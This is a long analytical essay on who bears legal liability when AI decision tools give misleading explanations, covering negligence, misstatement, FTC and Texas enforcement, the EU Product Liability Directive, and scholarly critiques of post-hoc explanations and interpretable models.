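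American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) to decide whether a defendant was careless. The defendant was careless if the precaution they skipped would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a hospital could test its sepsis tool on the records of past child patients for $15,000, and skipping the test adds a 2% chance of an injury worth $2 million. The expected loss from skipping it is $40,000, so a reasonable hospital would run the test. Real cases rarely have such exact numbers, but the comparison is still useful.

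Relying on SHAP alone tends to count against an operator, because it could easily have checked the explanation by changing one input and rerunning the model. An operator would also now struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the problem, because many published experiments show explanations changing between runs. A claimant suing a bank could cite the regulators' model risk guidance as evidence of what careful banks do, even though the guidance isn't binding.

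The defence is stronger for a small hospital that followed the maker's instructions and had no access to the model's internals. It can argue that the maker should have run the tests. But it can't rely entirely on other hospitals doing the same. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held tug owners responsible for losing two barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though most tug owners at the time didn't supply them.

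The hospital is the most likely defendant, since an employer is liable for its doctors' negligence at work. The family may also sue the maker if it designed the explanation screen carelessly.

Negligence is much less useful to Alice because courts generally don't compensate pure economic loss, which is money lost without injury or property damage. The main exception is for careless statements.

### Careless statements and half-truths

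The leading English case is about a credit reference. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, an advertising agency asked whether its client Easipower could pay its bills, and Easipower's bank gave a favourable reply. Easipower then went into liquidation, and the agency lost about £17,000. In 1963 the House of Lords accepted that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it, even if the only loss is financial. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given its reply "without responsibility".

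A lender could put a similar disclaimer on a refusal letter, but in the UK it would probably be less effective today. Since 1977, a business has had to show that any exclusion of its liability for negligence is reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor use a disclaimer against an ordinary house buyer who had relied on a careless valuation.

The American equivalent is section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute. It applies when someone in business carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions, and a person loses money by justifiably relying on it. The supplier is normally liable only to a limited group whom they mean to guide.

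Alice's letter is addressed to her, so she is in that group if anyone is. But the lender could argue that the letter explains a past decision and doesn't advise her what to do next, and that a personal loan isn't a business transaction. She could reasonably answer the first point by saying that refusal notices are meant partly to let people correct mistakes. Under Section 552, someone with a public duty to give information can also be liable to the people that duty protects, but it isn't clear that a court would treat a lender's notice this way.

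Accurate but incomplete explanations are harder to judge. Silence alone usually isn't a misrepresentation, but a true statement can be one if what it omits makes it misleading.

A lender tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. The applicant turns down other offers of credit, finds a job that pays £50,000 and applies again, but the lender refuses because of a quirk in the model. The lender's statement was true and didn't mention £50,000, but almost anyone would take it to mean that earning more can't hurt. If the lender knew about the quirk, this is a strong case of a half-truth. If it had never looked for one, the applicant would have to prove that a careful lender would have tested incomes above £45,000 before sending the statement.

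A letter with four true reasons and a statement that other factors also counted is hard to call misleading, even if it leaves out most of the model. An incomplete explanation is therefore most likely to create liability when it encourages the reader to act but omits something that would change what they do.

The party that gave the explanation usually pays, which in lending means the operator. Damages usually put claimants where they would have been if nobody had misled them. Alice could recover the £400 she wasted, but probably not the value of a loan that the model would have refused anyway.

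American law more easily covers a misleading explanation that leads to physical injury. Section 311 of the same Restatement applies when someone is injured because they reasonably acted on careless false information, or when their action injures other people it could foreseeably endanger. It fits the sepsis case well, because the doctor relied on the explanation and the patient was hurt.

### The Air Canada chatbot

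*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known decision on whether a company is responsible for what its AI system tells a customer. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked from the same answer, ruled out applications after travel.

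Moffatt sued for negligent misrepresentation, which in Canada has five elements: a duty of care, an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance, and a resulting loss. The tribunal found all five. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answers because the chatbot was part of its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

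By the same principle, a lender that has a language model write its refusal letters can't blame the model if a letter gives a false reason. Air Canada had published the correct rule on a linked page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. A lender that sends a misleading summary with a link to the full model card could expect a similar ruling.

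How the tribunal handled missing evidence may matter even more for explanations. Air Canada didn't produce evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal inferred that the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. A lender that can't produce the explanation it gave, or the model behind it, risks the same inference.

But *Moffatt* is a weak precedent. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions don't bind any court. It decided the case on written evidence, with an employee representing Air Canada, and Moffatt had no lawyer. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described the ruling as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as a small step from earlier cases, in which people were liable for automated tools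 they had programmed in advance.

The decision also leaves open most of the questions a court would have to settle about explanations. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal never considered how much testing would have been enough. The airline referred to its contract terms without supplying them, so it remains unclear whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it. Anyone could confirm the chatbot's error by reading the written rule it got wrong, but an applicant who receives a list of SHAP values has nothing similar to check them against.

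### Deceptive claims about AI products

A regulator can act against a misleading claim about a model without finding anyone who relied on it. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that a representation or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. As Free Press (2026) notes in comments to the FTC, the agency doesn't have to show that any particular consumer was deceived, which is the most difficult step in a case like Alice's.

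In the FTC's case against Workado, the advertised accuracy figure didn't apply to the way customers used the product. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as more than 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the developers had trained or tuned the model to classify only academic writing, while customers mostly wanted to check marketing text. On non-academic text written by AI, the tool was right about 53% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

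The FTC announced a final order that bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. Under the proposed order, according to the accompanying analysis, Workado would also have to post a summary of the supporting evidence within a day of making a claim, which comes close to requiring an honest model card. But none of the provisions listed in that analysis refunds customers.

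Workado is one of several such cases. Sayyed's (2026) comments to the FTC list recent actions against DoNotPay, IntelliVision and Evolv over claims about what their AI products could do. In August, the FTC (2026) also finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 to settle allegations of false claims about an "Active Listening" marketing service.

Texas brought an early case about a medical AI system against Pieces Technologies, which sold generative AI software that summarized hospital patients' conditions and treatment. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that, according to the state, such claims led four major hospitals to give the company their patients' data. The state alleged that the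 advertised rate was probably inaccurate.

Even if it found no errors, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries to support its claim with 95% confidence. If the true error rate is one in 100,000 and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in n summaries is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches about 300,000. Finding no errors in 3,000 summaries would only support a rate below about one in 1,000.

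Under the settlement, whenever Pieces advertises a figure like this in the next five years, it must define the measure and disclose how it calculated the result, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about limitations it knows or reasonably could know of, and about misuses that make errors more likely. This is a useful standard for any accuracy figure on a model card, because "reasonably could know" covers problems the company never looked for but should have.

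Pieces denies wrongdoing and denies that it misstated its hallucination rate. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* adds that the settlement wasn't financial. The settlement therefore doesn't establish that the figures were false, and nobody received compensation. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Section 17.58*, a later breach of the settlement would count as initial evidence that Pieces had violated the state's deceptive practices law, and individuals generally keep their own right to sue.

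Most of these cases concern advertising for a product as a whole. In its case against the student lender Earnest, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office applied the same kind of law to explanations of individual decisions. It alleged that giving applicants inaccurate reasons was itself an unfair and deceptive practice, because it prevented them from understanding their own creditworthiness. Earnest denied this, and no court has tested the argument. The argument is promising for applicants because, under it, giving a false reason is unlawful whether or not the refusal was justified.

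In a draft policy statement published on 1 July 2026, the FTC also took the broader position that steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users can be deceptive, because companies market their models as giving the best answer they can (Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) summarises the argument). Applied widely, this would make almost any hidden adjustment to a model a possible violation. However, the draft originated in a narrower order from President Trump, who told the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when developers alter outputs because of state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

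In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government would make itself the arbiter of truth. Their objection is much weaker when the regulator only compares a company's stated test result with its actual one, as in Workado, because anyone can repeat a test, while people often disagree about the correct answer to an open question.

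### The EU's new product liability rules

A patient in the EU may soon be able to claim compensation from the tool's maker without proving carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if they took every reasonable care. It defines software as a product and covers AI systems whether the customer installs them or uses them through the cloud.

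The manufacturer is the main defendant. A company also counts as the manufacturer if it puts its own name on someone else's product, or if it substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into service. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer. A hospital that only uses a tool it bought isn't liable under the Directive, but one that builds a tool for its own use may be.

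#### Can an explanation be defective?

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presents the product, including in its instructions, and any reasonably foreseeable use. If the product is meant to prevent harm, they must also consider whether it failed to do so. This would help the family of the patient whom the sepsis tool wrongly scored as low risk.

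Legal claims over explanations are less certain because the law treats information differently from software. The European Union specifies in the law's recitals (introductory notes that help courts interpret it) that information is not a product. The Court of Justice ruled similarly under the old rules in 2021, holding that bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed a column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes.

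A model card or a refusal letter is therefore probably not a product by itself. But a list of reasons on the sepsis tool's screen is part of how the software works, and the maker can foresee that doctors will act on it. The family can argue that a tool isn't safe if it gives a correct alert with a dangerously misleading reason. The maker would reply that the reason is only information, as in the horseradish case. The family's argument seems better, since the software generates the reason for a particular patient and the maker designed it to influence treatment. No court has decided the point under the new rules.

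A more complete model card wouldn't necessarily protect the maker. According to the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a maker can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. If the sepsis tool is unsafe for children and the maker could foresee that hospitals would use it on them, a warning in the card may not be enough. The recitals also state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

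#### Getting evidence about the model

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. With many AI systems, that would be nearly impossible without access to the maker's records, so the Directive gives courts two ways to help.

A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present technical evidence in an understandable form and to create new documents by compiling or sorting the evidence it has. This would probably cover a readable summary of the sepsis tool's logs, but it may not cover new tests on the model, because those would produce new results.

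The court must presume that the product is defective if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, or if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Under the recitals, a lack of legally required logging counts as such a breach, so a maker gains little by keeping poor records.

A further presumption is designed for complex cases. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold:

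- the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity
- the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely

One example of complexity in the recitals is a case that would require the claimant "to explain the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant doesn't have to prove the difficulty or explain which features of the system create it. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

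This greatly reduces the disadvantage of not understanding the model. The family in the sepsis case wouldn't need to work out why the tool listed surgery first. They could show that it gave misleading reasons for several similar patients, and the maker would then have to prove that the tool was safe. The presumption covers the whole link between the defect and the damage, but it is unclear how courts will treat a disputed question about the doctor, such as whether a better explanation would have led to faster treatment. A court could still expect ordinary evidence on that question because it isn't a technical question about the product.

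A maker can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the maker knew. A maker could hardly use this defence for a flaw that someone could have found by changing one input and rerunning the model.

Two further rules protect the injured person. The maker can't use a contract to limit its liability to that person, and it can't pay less compensation because someone else, such as the doctor, was also at fault. It can try to recover part of the money from other liable companies afterwards.

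#### When the rules apply

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products placed on the market after that date, but a correction in May 2026 changed this. Older products stay under the old rules. Under the recitals, however, a substantially modified product counts as newly marketed at the time of the modification, even if the change comes through a software update. A 2025 sepsis tool could therefore come under the new rules after a major update in 2027.

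Many countries are late in writing the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Austria's consultation on its draft closed on 12 November, but Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that the government still hadn't put a bill before parliament. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also apply the new rules.

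A country's delay in implementing the Directive matters to claimants because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until the country passes its law, they have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible. They may also have a claim against the state for the delay.

The national laws won't be identical either. Reed Smith notes that Finland doesn't allow the defence based on scientific knowledge, and that Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". It is uncertain whether EU law allows this wording, since countries generally can't make these rules stricter or more lenient.

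### Financial loss and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

None of this helps Alice much. The Product Liability Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, with exceptions for professional property and data. Under its recitals, pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't create liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that handle money: a company that sells one under its own brand is liable for injuries, but not for lost money. JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its agent.

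The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. It could have helped people claim for financial loss or discrimination where national law already allowed compensation, but it would not have created a new right to compensation.

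The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act. But the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and fines for breaking them, and gives an injured person no general right to compensation. Someone who loses money because of an AI system still has to prove fault under national law, without the evidence rules that will help an injured patient.

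### Which losses nobody pays for

| Basis of claim | What the claimant must show about the explanation or model | Who usually pays | Losses it often misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | A reasonable operator or maker would have found the problem | The operator, sometimes the maker | Pure economic loss |
| Negligent misstatement | The explanation was false or misleading, and the claimant reasonably relied on it | Whoever gave the explanation, usually the operator | Harm to people who didn't act on it, and the value of a loan they wouldn't have received |
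| Deceptive practices (US) | A claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important | The company that made the claim | Losses in cases that end without compensation |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | The product, including how the maker presents it, was unsafe | The maker or importer | Pure economic loss, discrimination and privacy violations |

The laws that require explanations give credit applicants a partial remedy. A US lender that breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act must compensate the applicant for actual losses, and may also owe an individual applicant up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In the EU, the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of their data rights. Under both laws, the applicant first has to find out that the explanation was wrong.

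Many small losses are likely to go unpaid even when the law is on the applicant's side. Suppose a lender's program gives 20,000 refused applicants the wrong main reason for their refusal, and each wastes £50 acting on it. Together they lose £1 million, but hardly anyone would sue for £50. Even with a clear screenshot and no need for a lawyer, Moffatt waited about 15 months for C$650.88 in damages.

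Combining the claims would make a lawsuit worth the cost, but they are difficult to combine when each person has to prove reliance. One applicant may have spent £50 on a credit report, another may have ignored the letter, and a third may have lowered their score by closing a credit card. A regulator can avoid this problem by suing over the misleading statement itself, but the 20,000 applicants still bear the £1 million loss unless the regulator also obtains refunds.

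## Should after-the-fact explanations count as accountability at all?

A refused applicant who acts on a wrong explanation usually bears the loss. Some computer scientists and lawyers think better explanation programs won't solve this, and that the law shouldn't accept a post-hoc explanation as an account of a contested decision.

### Explanations chosen by an interested party

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Two engineers who are debugging a model both want to find the fault. A lender and a refused applicant have no such common goal, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal. The argument has four premises:

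1. The law mostly calls for explanations where the two sides have opposed interests.
2. An explanation helps someone contest a decision, or do better next time, only if it is true.
3. A complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so many different explanations are equally defensible.
4. The organisation that used the model decides which of them to give.

An interested party can choose an explanation that favors it, and a court would have no standard for judging that explanation wrong. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations can't achieve their legal purpose.

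Their experiments support the third premise. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP values for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for the same classifier trained on random labels. A plausible list of reasons therefore doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

But some questions about a model have only one answer, such as whether a particular applicant would have been approved with £1,000 less debt, so the premise is too strong if it means that every question has many. The law can also narrow the lender's choice, as the US commentary does by naming two comparison groups for adverse action notices. A regulator could even set the method for all lenders in advance, although the lender's choice of model would still affect the explanation.

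The legal part of the argument is also out of date. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues found it unclear how far EU law required explanations. The Court of Justice has since held, in the Dun & Bradstreet case, that people can demand an explanation of the procedure actually applied to their data. The ruling strengthens the second premise, because a convenient but untrue account now clearly falls short of the law.

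The best reply is that even a partial explanation from an interested party can expose a mistake. If a lender cites a default on a car loan to an applicant who has never had a car loan, the applicant has grounds to challenge the decision. An explanation is also more credible when it makes the lender look bad. A lender has no motive to falsely say that it marked an applicant down for living in a particular neighbourhood. For the same reason, an explanation that makes the lender look good deserves much less weight.

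Bordt and colleagues add that explanations are redundant for an outside examiner. To check whether an explanation matches the model, the examiner must be able to run the model, and could then skip the explanation and test directly whether, for example, the model approves men more often than women. This argument is convincing when the examiner is a regulator, but not for an applicant, who has only one decision and can't run the model. Even a regulator can't examine every lender at once, and complaints about odd explanations can help it decide which ones to examine.

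### Another model's reasons

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object that after-the-fact explanations don't give people the reasons they were promised. Legislators ask for the reasons behind a decision, but a method like LIME fits a simple model around the case and explains that model rather than the one that made the decision. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design".

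They compare the method to a court clerk explaining a judge's decision. A judge refuses someone parole, and the clerk, who doesn't know why, looks through that morning's cases. Everyone the judge released had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, so the clerk gives the lack of a diploma as the reason. The pattern is real, but the judge may never have considered diplomas, and a prisoner who spends a year earning one could be refused again.

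Their main example is an invented law school that uses a neural network to admit students based on college grades and an entrance test. A straight-line approximation of the network works well for average applicants. For someone with a very high test score of 175, the line implies that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, but the network requires at least 3.4. Such an applicant who raised their average to 3.2 because of this explanation would be rejected again.

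The example slightly misrepresents LIME, which would fit a new line for each applicant. Babic and Cohen reply that this is worse, because the line that explains one refusal may imply that the school should have admitted somebody else it refused. But the true reasons for refusal can differ between applicants. If the network's boundary between admission and refusal is curved, better grades may help one applicant most, while a better test score may help another most.

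The objection is weaker against other kinds of explanation. Exact SHAP values are averages of the deployed model's own outputs, so they describe that model, even though very different models can have the same values. A counterfactual that the lender has tested on the deployed model is a fact about that model. Babic and Cohen limit their criticism to LIME and similar methods, and accept that letting people run a model themselves can have some benefit.

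### Legitimate reasons and human reasons

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar whose view Babic and Cohen discuss, thinks people mainly need a justification. On this view, a bank can give any legitimate reason that fits the applicant's data, such as a low income, even if something else produced the refusal.

Babic and Cohen answer with the example of a racist judge who cites a lack of remorse to justify harsh sentences for Black defendants but never for white defendants. Each sentence looks justified by itself, and the discrimination appears only when someone compares the cases. I think this is a strong answer, and in US consumer credit the principle is close to settled law, since a lender must name the factors it actually considered.

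A better objection is that people reconstruct their own reasons too. Peters makes this point in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), in a debate with the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen about whether scientists can trust AI systems whose workings they can't see. Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who defends a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques on the scan, her training and her accurate record. Nobody can check which features of the scan her brain used, yet her colleagues reasonably accept the diagnosis. A tested AI system that highlights the same plaques could offer similar grounds.

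Babic and Cohen respond that we accept reconstructed reasons from judges because judges can't do any better. With an interpretable model, we can see the actual reasons for a decision, so that justification doesn't apply. This response works only if an interpretable model is available for the job. But even with a complex model, a lender can do more than offer a reconstruction. It can change one fact in an application and run the model again, which it can't do with a loan officer who remembers the first version.

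Peters doesn't think accuracy alone earns trust. Developers should also have experts verify the model, work with the scientists who will use it, keep monitoring it, and make sure its explanations are consistent and sufficiently faithful. They can test faithfulness, for example, by hiding the features an explanation names and seeing whether the model's performance falls.

These conditions suit science, and probably much of medicine, better than lending. Scientists and developers both want the right classification, so they are in what Bordt and colleagues would call a cooperative setting. Alice, the refused applicant, is not in a cooperative setting, and a good overall record doesn't show that the lender was right about her.

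### Evidence of discrimination

In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) asked whether post-hoc explanations could satisfy the definitions in EU non-discrimination law. They concluded that these methods can't guarantee the insights they produce. They consider the methods often useful, but argue that nobody should rely on them alone to ensure that high-stakes decisions are fair.

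Explanations have a different weakness for each of the two main kinds of discrimination in EU law. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. An explanation can miss direct discrimination, because a feature with a SHAP value of zero can still change the decision. It can also suggest direct discrimination where there is none.

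*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of the second mistake. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, included race as a factor, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. In that case, the simple model could predict the scores well and still misrepresent how COMPAS produced them.

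That wouldn't show that COMPAS is fair, because indirect discrimination works through this kind of correlation. It occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Suppose a lender refuses 35% of women and 20% of men, and sends every refused woman a letter truthfully saying that her employment history was too short. None of the letters reveals the 15-percentage-point gap or whether the lender has a good reason for it. A claimant needs the approval rates for both groups to show the gap.

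Explanations can still help start a case. Under EU equality law, a claimant generally has to present facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the other side must then prove there was none. A letter stating that career breaks counted against the applicant could be one of those facts, but one that mentions nothing suspicious shouldn't end the case.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

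Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations because they are not completely faithful to the model. If an explanation gave the same answer as a complex model in every case, an organisation could discard the model and use the explanation. An explanation that still needs the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody who receives it can tell whether they are that person. Rudin concludes that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

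The argument works against any simple account offered as a substitute for the whole model, but a limited statement about a complex model can still be true. For example, "You would have been approved with £2,000 less debt" can be true without predicting any other case.

COMPAS also illustrates the practical benefits of a simpler model. It uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of the entries and the mistakes are independent, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

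1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 73%

Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that the CORELS program learned from data on one Florida county. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two models had similar error rates on that data, and a defendant could check the three rules in a minute.

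The defendant could also see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women. An interpretable rule may still be unlawful, but people can argue about the rule itself.

Rudin also expects interpretable models to be common. When many models perform equally well on a task (a large Rashomon set), at least one of them is often simple enough to understand. But models C and D from the earlier example, which each use a single feature and agree on every past applicant, can still treat a new applicant differently. The lender can explain either model completely and would still have to justify choosing it over the other.

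A model can also be interpretable to an expert but useless to an applicant. Babic and Cohen imagine an admissions rule with 10,000 inputs. Each weight might be clear, but no applicant could use the rule to plan. A lender with such a model would have to summarise it, although anyone with access to the model could check the summary against it exactly.

### The accuracy cost for tables of data

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. For data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or missed payments, Rudin often finds no significant difference in accuracy between simple and complex models once the data is carefully prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained more from understanding its results, which revealed errors in the data, and its most accurate models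 were simple.

This evidence is several years old and relies heavily on one researcher's projects. A 2026 study of cardiovascular screening using a glass-box model supports the same conclusion. Its title attributes the accuracy reported in that field to target leakage (inputs that give away the outcome) rather than the type of model. The finding is about health surveys, so a lender would still have to make the comparison on its own data.

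The other side also has a mathematical argument. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can't be more accurate than the best model overall. That is true, but it doesn't show how large the accuracy gap is, or whether a developer with limited data would find the best complex model.

Overall accuracy can also hide who benefits. In Babic and Cohen's invented data on 150 law school applicants, a simple linear model makes nine mistakes, wrongly admitting eight people and wrongly rejecting one. The neural network makes six, wrongly admitting four and wrongly rejecting two. The more accurate model is better for the school but worse for applicants who deserve a place. A lender that claims its complex model is more accurate should have to report both kinds of mistake.

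### Interpretable language models

Simple rules don't work on a written loan application or a photograph of a payslip. Rudin thinks some interpretability can be built into image models without losing accuracy, but accepts that it is much harder to define for images. For text, the most ambitious recent attempt is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

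Steerling has an extra layer of concepts just before its output. The developers labelled the training text with more than 33,000 named concepts, and the model also learns unnamed ones. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and a remainder. A lender could in principle see how much a concept such as "unstable employment" raised the score of the word "refuse".

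To measure the penalty from adding the concept layer, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller language models with and without it, using widely varying amounts of computing power. They report a small penalty that stays constant with scale. This is the most informative comparison because the models shared the same design and training data. However, it comes from the model's own developer, and the fitted trends are uncertain.

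Steerling itself is clearly weaker than the better models of its size:

| Model | Average before instruction training (7 tests) | Average after instruction training (6 tests) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Instruction training teaches a model to answer requests, so the second column is closer to what a lender would use, and there Steerling is almost 22 points behind LLaMA3. The developers of the comparison models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so these gaps don't measure how much performance is lost by making a model interpretable. But a lender has to choose among existing models, and all of these are far behind the leading systems of late 2026.

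The explanations also have limits. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model, since the network that produces the concepts is still opaque. After instruction training, concepts account for about 89% of the output by their measure, but this includes concepts without names. Labels can also be incomplete. In their example, a concept named "sports" carries hidden information about gender. A concept named "stable employment" could do the same in a loan decision, and the lender's explanation would then appear to have nothing to do with gender.

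### A default in favour of interpretable models

Rudin considers a ban on complex models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Babic and Cohen do not support a general ban, which they think would hold back innovation. They would make interpretable models the default and require evidence before anyone uses an opaque one. For criminal justice and the allocation of donor organs, they would accept a less accurate model if people could see how it worked.

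For loan decisions based on tables of data, the default seems right, and the reporting duty would enforce it with little extra work. The lender would have to build a simple model and publish the comparison, much as some bank supervisors want developers to justify complexity. The default is harder to defend for text and images until interpretable models perform better. Rudin also expects resistance from companies that sell predictions, because it is difficult to charge for a rule that fits on an index card.

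### Uses that survive the criticism

The case against post-hoc explanations barely affects their use in debugging. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of machine used rather than the patient's condition. Rudin accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem. Engineers can check such an explanation by covering the word and running the model again, and if it is wrong, they lose only some time.

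Explanations can also help people contest errors in their data, but a short list of top reasons does this poorly. A defendant who saw only four of the 130 COMPAS factors would miss most typing mistakes. A complete list of the inputs and their recorded values would be much better, and the operator can supply it however complex the model is.

Advice on what to change is worth giving if the operator has tested it on the deployed model. Advice from a stand-in model can waste a year of someone's life, as in the law school example. Even tested advice can stop working when the model changes. When Bordt and colleagues took counterfactuals that worked for one credit model and tried them on another type of model trained for the same task, fewer than half still worked. A lender should tell applicants that the advice applies to the current model and may change.

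An after-the-fact explanation can't prove that a lender is acting lawfully. An explanation that names a forbidden factor is a good reason to investigate, but one that names only permitted factors can't show that the lender treats women and men equally. To show that, the lender needs results from the deployed model across many applicants.

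## What assurance should operators owe about behaviour the explanation cannot capture?

Even if nobody can explain a lender's whole model, the lender can test how it treats many applicants, publish the findings, and name someone who will answer for them. Auditors call a supported statement like this assurance. It helps people judge how far to trust the lender's refusal letters, each of which covers only one decision, and shows which cases nobody has checked.

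### Duties that build on existing practice

The duties in this table mostly extend work that careful lenders already do. The costs are for a lender that refuses 20,000 applications a year.

| Duty | Part of the gap it closes | Cost | Who supports it | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run each explanation five times and report how often the reasons change | Unstable reasons, like Alice's | About 280 hours of computing a year, at ten seconds a run | The experiments by Hwang and colleagues make the case for it | Stable reasons can still be wrong |
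| Change an input and rerun the deployed model | Reasons that the model's behaviour contradicts | Little computing, but staff have to judge the results | Bilodeau and colleagues; the Earnest settlement requires validated reasons | It covers only the changes that somebody thought to try |
| Monitor the model after release | New kinds of customer and changed conditions | Permanent staff time | US bank supervisors and the EU AI Act | Refused applicants leave no repayment record |
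| Link every letter to a model version, its settings and the applicant's data | Explanations of the wrong version | Storage and data security | The Earnest settlement | The lender keeps personal data for longer |
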